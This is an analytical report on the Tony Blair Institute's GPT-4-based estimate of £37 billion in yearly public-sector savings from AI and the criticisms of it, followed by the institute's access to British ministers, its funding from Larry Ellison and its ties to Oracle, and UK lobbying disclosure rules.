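### The estimate of £37 billion a year

The much larger promised saving is in staff time. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), which the Tony Blair Institute published five days after Labour won the general election, estimated how much of it AI could save. The researchers started with O*NET, an American database that breaks occupations down into tasks. They wrote that asking experts about every task would have been unmanageable, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead.

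GPT-4 first sorted 19,281 tasks by features that affect whether AI can do them. The researchers put the results into a second prompt, along with a provisional verdict on whether AI could do each task. In the last stage, GPT-4 matched each task to a type of tool, estimated the time it would save and assessed whether it would be cost-effective. The researchers combined these answers with British data on who works in the public sector, and then with the wage bill.

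| Step | Share of staff time | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Public-sector wage bill, 2022–23 | All | £240 billion |
| Time AI could save | A fifth | £48 billion |
| The same, without stretched professions | A sixth | £41 billion |
| After long-run running costs of about £4 billion | – | £37 billion |

A sixth of £240 billion is £40 billion, so the unrounded share must be slightly higher. TBI sensibly assumed that people in stretched professions, including doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers, would use the time saved to work less unpaid overtime. But they make up 2.3 million of the nearly six million public employees. For the state to save a sixth of the whole wage bill without them, everyone else would have to save more than a quarter of their time.

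In May 2024 Macon-Cooney and colleagues put the gain at £40 billion a year after costs, "amounting to £200 billion over a five-year forecast". That total is five times £40 billion, so it requires the full saving from the first day. In July TBI assumed that government would largely complete the rollout over two parliamentary terms, a timetable it called ambitious, and noted that government IT projects typically take nearly four years. On that timetable, most of the savings come late, while spending on data, training and redundancies starts early. The cumulative net saving after five years falls to £15 billion, less than a tenth of the May figure. TBI's ratio of benefits to costs over those years, 1.8 to 1, implies gross savings of about £34 billion and costs of about £19 billion.

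The Tony Blair Institute calculates that the net benefits are only somewhat sensitive to the cost and speed of the rollout. That may be true over decades, but within one parliament, which is how far ahead ministers budget, speed explains nearly all the difference between £200 billion and £15 billion.

### Asking a model what models can do

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole method. TBI's researchers had conceded that language models may not give reliable results, and had tried to address this by prompting GPT-4 in more than one way. Bender told the news site 404 Media that "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis", as quoted in PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Insitute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024).

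TBI replied that it had built on earlier academic papers and empirical research. Its researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 on about 200 tasks, comparing its output with expert assessments and published experiments, before using them on the remaining tasks. Blair had said that there was "no definitive precision in these types of predictive figures". The reply refutes the charge that TBI simply asked ChatGPT for a number, but it is a weaker defence of the number itself, because 200 tasks are about 1 per cent of the total.

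The best check in the paper compares the estimates with an experiment on real workers. For management analysts and project managers, whose work resembled the tasks in the experiment, TBI's method gave estimated time savings of 24.7 and 19.5 per cent, very close to the measured result. This supports the method for office work of this kind, but it is little evidence that the estimates are accurate for prison officers or council planners.

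TBI also argued that a language model offers a form of "wisdom of the crowd", since its training text reflects what many people know. This works only if the crowd knows the answer, and in 2024 hardly anyone had measured how much time AI would save a benefits officer. Much of the writing on the subject came from companies selling AI.

In *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, Dallas Card doubted that human experts would have done much better than GPT-4, because they too would have been judging tasks out of context. For example, one O*NET task involves compiling and analysing data on drainage and the location of structures for environmental reports. People probably use some kind of AI for this already, and better tools would change the task as well as speed it up, so it isn't clear what saving an expert should estimate. Card added that TBI hadn't published enough detail for anyone to replicate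 the results. TBI could have fixed that by releasing its prompts and GPT-4's answers.

He also noted that earlier OpenAI research on the same database had used human annotators alongside GPT-4. That research measured which tasks language models could affect and, by design, did not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. It is a reasonable precedent for sorting tasks, but not for estimating wage savings from the results.

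### From minutes to money

TBI openly acknowledged that time saved becomes money only if the government employs fewer people. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported that the plan would remove about 1.15 million jobs over two decades, at a cost of £24 billion in redundancy payments. Ministers could instead spend the gains on more frontline staff. TBI calculated that a saving of 1 per cent of GDP would pay for an NHS workforce about a third larger. But a government that spent the gains this way would not get the reduction in debt that TBI also advertised.

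Cutting posts is also harder than adding up the minutes saved. If 20 people in different offices each save 5 per cent of their week, they free the equivalent of one full-time job, but none of their jobs has disappeared. Managers have to reorganise the work before they can cut a post.

The government's own estimate has similar problems. Ministers have put the savings and productivity gains from digital technology, including AI, at £45 billion a year. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, DSIT told a parliamentary committee that it had assumed technology could automate all routine tasks and 10 per cent of the others. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, said he didn't know what a routine task was and wasn't sure the government did either. He thought service improvements worth £45 billion might be possible, but without a matching cut in spending.

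### Time-use diaries and trials

A better starting point is how British public servants spend their working time. *Mapping the potential*, an Alan Turing Institute study by Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues (2025), used a pilot survey by the Office for National Statistics in which public-sector workers kept diaries of their working days. The study found that generative AI could support activities taking up 41 per cent of public-sector time, ranging from 33 per cent in healthcare to 49 per cent in education. The share was 38 per cent for frontline workers and 46 per cent for others.

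This appears to confirm TBI's claim that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of tasks, but supporting an activity is very different from saving the time spent on it. To save a fifth of all time, AI would have to halve the time people spend on every activity it could support. Education, the sector with the most potential, also employs many of the teachers whose jobs TBI had promised to leave alone.

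Government trials have found much smaller savings. In June 2025 the Government Digital Service reported on a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email and documents. They said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a standard working day. A fifth of the day would be nearly an hour and a half. In early 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which compared users' answers with those of colleagues without Copilot, put the saving at 19 minutes. Blair had said in 2024 that AI could automate 40 per cent of that department's tasks. Comparing his figure with these results is a little unfair to him, because Copilot doesn't process benefit claims and he had more specialised systems in mind.

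The Department for Business and Trade's 2025 evaluation of Copilot looked at output as well as time saved, and found no robust evidence that output rose. Users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without Copilot, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. Some specialised tools seem to do better. Coyle, a Cambridge economist, cited a council's claim that AI had cut administrative time in adult social care by 44 per cent. The council used the time to start reducing its backlog, which helps people waiting for care but doesn't reduce the wage bill.

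The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, reviewed this kind of evidence in a May 2026 briefing. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the institute warned that a single estimate could help to justify billions in spending, and asked researchers to report ranges instead of one headline number. It also found that many estimates leave out lifetime costs. This criticism hardly applies to TBI's July paper, which included the cost of technology, staff, training and redundancies. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, made two criticisms that are more relevant to it. She criticised studies that use AI to assess which work AI can do, often without consulting the workers. She also criticised companies for in effect evaluating their own work, which is relevant because TBI wrote the paper with Faculty.

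Her criticism of self-reported savings also applies to the trials. People are poor judges of how long tasks take them, and some surveys didn't let them answer that AI had slowed them down. The AI Security Institute has piloted a stronger method, giving O*NET-based tasks to a representative sample of British workers under controlled conditions. This would replace GPT-4's estimates with measurements, though it would still test tasks in isolation from the jobs they belong to.

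### What better models change

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and agents can now carry out long tasks that it could not. This weakens the suspicion that TBI exaggerated what AI can do. If GPT-4's answers were too generous in 2024, many have probably come true since. The Copilot trials, which used the tools of late 2024, may well understate what a department could save today. TBI allowed for progress in a separate scenario, in which AI saves a further 1 per cent of staff time each year and the net gain reaches 1.9 per cent of GDP by 2050, compared with nearly 1.3 per cent with 2024's technology.

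Bender's objection still holds in a narrower form, because a correct guess is still not evidence. Card's objections are unaffected, because a newer model would still work from the same one-line descriptions of American jobs, and nobody outside TBI could rerun the original estimate. Better models may help departments clean up old data and rewrite old software, but officials still have to agree who may see which records, and Parliament may have to change the law.

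Better models also do not determine who gets the benefit. Parker described research with social workers who hoped that AI transcription would give them more time with the people they look after. Some of their managers suggested giving them more cases instead. TBI's £37 billion depends on a third choice, employing fewer social workers or fewer of the officials who support them.

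## Access to government and the dispute over funding

In a June 2023 report, TBI suggested that experts from technology companies spend a year inside government on a "tour of duty". After Labour won the July 2024 election, TBI sent one of its own staff, Tom Westgarth, who had co-written that report and the May 2024 plan to rebuild government around AI. He joined DSIT in November 2024 and worked there for 11 months on TBI's payroll. His posting was one of several ways TBI's ideas could reach ministers. Critics also worry about TBI's funding, because much of it comes from Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells databases and cloud services to governments.

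### Secondments and meetings

Westgarth says on his LinkedIn profile that he advised the government "on delivering" the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Shone (2026), in the openDemocracy article *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, described this as a key role in drafting the plan. "Delivering" a plan more naturally means carrying it out, and ministers published this one, under Matt Clifford's name, only two months after Westgarth arrived. He may have helped with both drafting and delivery, since Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) reported in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* that he joined the small team working on the plan.

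TBI replied that the secondment was public knowledge and that Westgarth had announced it at the time. The government said it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry. It added that it championed the whole technology sector rather than individual companies, and that the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to secondees. These replies address the charge of secrecy but not the objection that TBI was paying someone to work on a policy it was also campaigning for.

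Shone also reported that TBI had hired the senior civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme and seconded them straight back to their old job. Laura Gilbert, who had run Number 10's AI incubator, gave openDemocracy a different account. She said she was seconded from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research institute in Oxford that Ellison funds, and went back briefly to hand over to an interim replacement while her team moved into DSIT. TBI said she had agreed to help oversee the transfer. The Ellison Institute did not respond.

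Other records support Gilbert's account of who employed her. The Ellison Institute of Technology's *Dr Laura Gilbert* lists her as its head of AI for government, working jointly with TBI, and OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* describes her as spending one day a week on secondment to TBI and another at DSIT. But this hardly makes the arrangement more independent, because the Ellison Institute is closer to Ellison than TBI is. She left DSIT again after four months and became TBI's head of AI.

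TBI's contacts with Peter Kyle began while Labour was in opposition. In 2023 TBI paid for him to attend its science and technology programme in Brussels. During the 2024 election campaign Faculty, TBI's partner on the May 2024 plan, lent him a staff member one day a week for two months, a donation that Labour valued at £36,000. After Kyle became technology secretary, Blair met him privately and pressed the case for AI, arguing that Britain had "no other route to growth". Blair also stressed the importance of the planned National Data Library and encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute.

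In May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the library and attached its "initial scoping work" to his email. Former TBI staff have also taken government jobs. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin noted in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* that Kirsty Innes, a former director of TBI's digital government unit, became a special adviser at DSIT in September 2025. Outside DSIT, TBI also took part in a Treasury meeting on AI in public services in February 2026.

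Asked about such contacts, the government said it consults a wide range of people and publishes details of ministers' meetings every quarter. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) calls these releases vague and late. Even a prompt release would give only the date, the people present and a short description of the subject, so it couldn't show whether a minister changed their mind.

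### How much the access changed

The documents come closest to showing TBI's influence in the case of health data. In May 2024 TBI called for a "single front door" to NHS data, and for the data to be hosted outside the NHS but kept under government control. Less than two months after Labour's victory, the Department of Health invited in TBI's health policy director, Charlotte Refsum, and asked her to help design a public consultation on GP records and digital health ID. She then joined an official working group on data and technology for the NHS ten-year plan. According to Geoghegan and Bulman, the published plan contained both of TBI's ideas. A new health data research service, funded mostly by the government and hosted by Wellcome, a medical research charity, would act as the front door.

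TBI had therefore published the ideas first and helped advise on the plan that adopted them. This is good evidence that it contributed, but not that it was decisive. The department already wanted a consultation, and Wellcome had to be willing to host the service. Geoghegan and Bulman cite no drafts or minutes showing who persuaded whom.

Much of the AI agenda also had support before TBI gained this access. The taskforce and the compute programme were older than TBI's June 2023 paper, and Labour had put the data library in its manifesto. Kyle, who had been an adviser in Blair's second term, came into office urging governments to show "a sense of humility" towards large technology companies. A minister with those views would probably have looked for advisers who shared them. TBI failed to get some of what it wanted, including digital ID.

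This explanation has limits. Some of the other voices were close to TBI, including Faculty, which had its own employee in DSIT for four months from October 2024. A minister can also favour a policy without knowing what it should look like. Labour's library was little more than an idea at the time of the election, so its design was open to whoever did the early work. TBI did some of that work, and Kyle passed it on. TBI probably had more effect on the details and speed of policies than on whether ministers wanted them.

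### Ellison's donations and Oracle

The newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale published the main investigation of TBI's funding in September 2025, and Geoghegan and Bulman's article is one version of it. The reporters interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most anonymously, and used public records and freedom of information requests. They found that the Larry Ellison Foundation had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, a longer version by the newsrooms' Brazilian partner, splits the total into $130 million given between 2021 and 2023 and $218 million pledged since then.

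If the foundation paid the first sum evenly, it came to about $43 million a year, or about 30% of TBI's 2023 turnover of $145.3 million. The well-known British think tanks Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research each had an income of about £4.3 million. TBI replied that Ellison was one of many major funders. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, said there was "no conflict of interest" and that "donations are ringfenced". Ringfencing stops TBI from spending a gift on other purposes, but TBI still has an incentive to keep such a large donor happy, and money for one programme can free up funds for another.

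Oracle has a large stake in British policy. It has earned £1.1 billion from the public sector since the start of 2022, according to the procurement analysts Tussell. It also has formal links with TBI. Awo Ablo has sat on both boards, and TBI employs someone to manage the partnership. By 2023 the two organisations were holding joint retreats at TBI's London headquarters, and Oracle has hosted senior TBI staff at its headquarters in Texas. Former staff recalled earlier retreats at Ellison's properties.

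The more serious allegations depend on staff accounts. Former employees described their work abroad as "tech sales" and said that Oracle staff booked meetings with them to look for opportunities. One said Kenyan officials had heard so many pitches for Oracle that they spoke sarcastically of "Uncle Larry". Two recalled that sections on risk began to disappear from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a former data analyst who spoke on the record, said senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about unreliable electricity and weak cybersecurity in African countries.

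TBI's financial documents show that it offered technology-related support to one in five of the countries it worked with in 2020 and more than four in five in 2022. This confirms the change that staff described but not the reason for it, because Covid-19 vaccination programmes also needed new data systems in those years. Former staff may also have grievances, but several of their accounts agree, and some who gave them still admired Blair.

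TBI said it and Oracle are "two separate entities" and that it is proud of their joint work in some of the world's poorest countries. It denied advocating for Oracle's commercial interests or for any other technology provider. It said it works with such companies because it believes in technology, not the other way round, and that it is impartial and stays out of its clients' procurement. The Larry Ellison Foundation did not respond. Geoghegan and Bulman wrote that Oracle did not respond either, while Agência Pública reported that the company declined to comment.

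TBI's own publications are a better test of its denial than the anonymous quotations, because anyone can read them. In an August 2024 paper on preparing the NHS for AI, TBI found "good reasons" for building new digital health records on an existing Oracle system. It called using a platform run by Palantir, a rival, "a controversial option". Favouring one company's product over another's is hard to reconcile with TBI's claim that it does not advocate for any provider, although TBI may have believed that Oracle's system was better, and Palantir's NHS contract was controversial.

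Geoghegan and Bulman also gave a weaker example. TBI recommended linking data held by the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, which are all Oracle clients. The British government has given Oracle hundreds of contracts, so almost any large plan to link official data would involve some of its clients.

### The National Data Library

In February 2025 Blair interviewed Ellison by video link at the World Governments Summit in Dubai and asked what governments should do about AI. Ellison said they should begin by unifying all their data so that AI models could use it. He gave the NHS as an example, saying its data was valuable but too "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI published a paper on building the National Data Library, in which it called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose".

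The timing and the shared word "fragmented" prove very little, and neither shows that Ellison or Oracle commissioned the paper or even saw it before publication. Two weeks is a short time to research and write such a paper, and TBI had already called for linking the government's data in May 2024. "Fragmented" is an obvious description of records spread across hospitals, surgeries and departments.

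The earlier papers don't rule out Ellison's influence altogether, however, because his foundation had been funding TBI since 2021. In 2022 Blair recorded a video for Oracle praising their "shared vision" of unified electronic health records stored in one place. But Blair had wanted to connect people's records to the state since at least his identity cards scheme, long before the donations. Ellison may have chosen to fund someone who already agreed with him. If so, Blair didn't change his views for money, but a supplier's founder still paid to have them promoted much more widely.

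Blair's meeting with Kyle and Kyle's email to his officials are better evidence of a conflict of interest than the Dubai conversation. They show that TBI, which had received a very large donation from Oracle's founder, pressed a minister on a data project and then supplied early work for it. But they are not evidence that TBI steered the project towards Oracle.

Any benefit to Oracle would depend on the library's design. Some of the library's supporters want data from across government available for training and running AI models, while many technical experts want to limit the privacy risks of pooling it and keep the benefits in Britain. Cori Crider, an honorary professor of law at University College London, warned that "what's good for Larry Ellison may not be best for the NHS". Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked whether TBI was a "trojan horse for American lobbying". Her suspicion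 would be stronger if the scoping work favoured a system that only a few large companies could supply, and weaker if the design let departments change suppliers easily.

### Products and paying members

TBI may soon have a commercial interest of its own. *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* (Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva, 2026) reported that TBI had set up an "AI Incubator" to build tools for political leaders on top of existing language models. Unnamed insiders said TBI hoped to sell the tools to governments, particularly in the Gulf. The unfinished products reportedly included a dashboard to help leaders make decisions and a "policy black box" that would analyse a government's policies. TBI declined to comment. UKRI's *Dr Laura Gilbert* confirms that Gilbert leads an "AI Innovation Lab" at TBI, but does not confirm the sales plans.

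Some former staff doubted that a non-profit could compete with technology companies, and one said the products existed only on slides. If TBI brings them to market, it will be advising governments to adopt the kind of tool it sells. The black box already sounds rather like the "National Policy Twin" TBI recommended to British ministers in 2024.

The same report gives some reason to doubt that TBI is simply an extension of Ellison's business. According to its sources, he had planned to fund the incubator but changed his mind, and TBI went ahead with money from elsewhere in the organisation. TBI lost £3.2 million in 2024 and laid off dozens of staff towards the end of 2025.

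TBI also takes money from companies that want to meet politicians. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, used internal documents to show that membership of TBI's Global Network for Change starts at $25,000 a year. The benefits include "networking" at party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes". Microsoft, Amazon and Uber are members. TBI planned 21 events for Labour's September 2026 conference, including one where Uber's policy director was due to discuss self-driving cars with the roads minister.

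Sue Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption said the network "looks and smells like" cash for access. TBI replied that it had done nothing improper and does not lobby for members. It said the network is like any other sponsorship to cover the cost of events, and that it had a "rigorous independence policy" towards members and sponsors. The documents show that TBI sells opportunities to meet politicians, but not that any member bought a decision. *Tony's minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) added one source's claim that a company had paid £500,000. TBI accused the reporters of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" and refused to answer further questions.

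### What the rules cover

British law requires very little disclosure of any of this. Under a 2014 Act, a VAT-registered business or individual must register as a consultant lobbyist if it communicates with a minister or permanent secretary on behalf of a paying client. The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* (2025) describes how the registrar applied this test to TBI, focusing on a meeting with the investment minister in January 2025. TBI said at first that it was a not-for-profit and did no paid lobbying for third parties. The registrar pointed out that not-for-profits are not exempt and asked whether any of those present were paying clients. TBI said that none were.

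In December 2025 the registrar concluded that TBI had not carried out unregistered consultant lobbying. The decision relied on TBI's assurances and came nine months before the reports about the corporate network. It does not settle whether donations affect TBI's advice, because an organisation can press its own views on ministers without registering, whoever funds it. *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*, a blog post by the chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission (the official standards body), puts consultants' share of all lobbying at just 4 to 6 per cent.

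Separate Business Appointment Rules apply to officials who leave government. In April 2026 DSIT's head of AI incubation joined TBI as an engineer, less than two weeks after leaving the civil service. DSIT (2026) barred him for a year from lobbying the government for TBI, but allowed him to deal with the government on TBI's work "on matters aligned with government policy". When ministers share much of TBI's agenda, that exception could cover most of what TBI does. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reported that the commission had found no meaningful penalties for breaking the rules.

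These rules are poorly suited to someone who returns to government on secondment, because a secondee works for the department instead of lobbying it from outside. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole. The ethics rules the government mentioned still apply to a secondee's conduct, but the public can't learn from them who is paying the secondee's salary.

Zack Polanski, the Green Party leader, was among those who demanded more transparency about TBI in 2026. That July the commission proposed a register of all lobbyists, including organisations that lobby for themselves, which would have to say how they are funded. It also wanted ministers to disclose informal meetings at party conferences. TBI would then have to declare money such as Ellison's alongside its contacts with ministers. On 24 November the Labour MP Phil Brickell complained in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why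 is my government waiting?* (2026), which Geoghegan introduced, that the government had still not responded. Even if ministers accept every recommendation, they may not have to publish details of postings like Westgarth's. Spotlight on Corruption listed publishing those details among the reforms that go further than the commission's.
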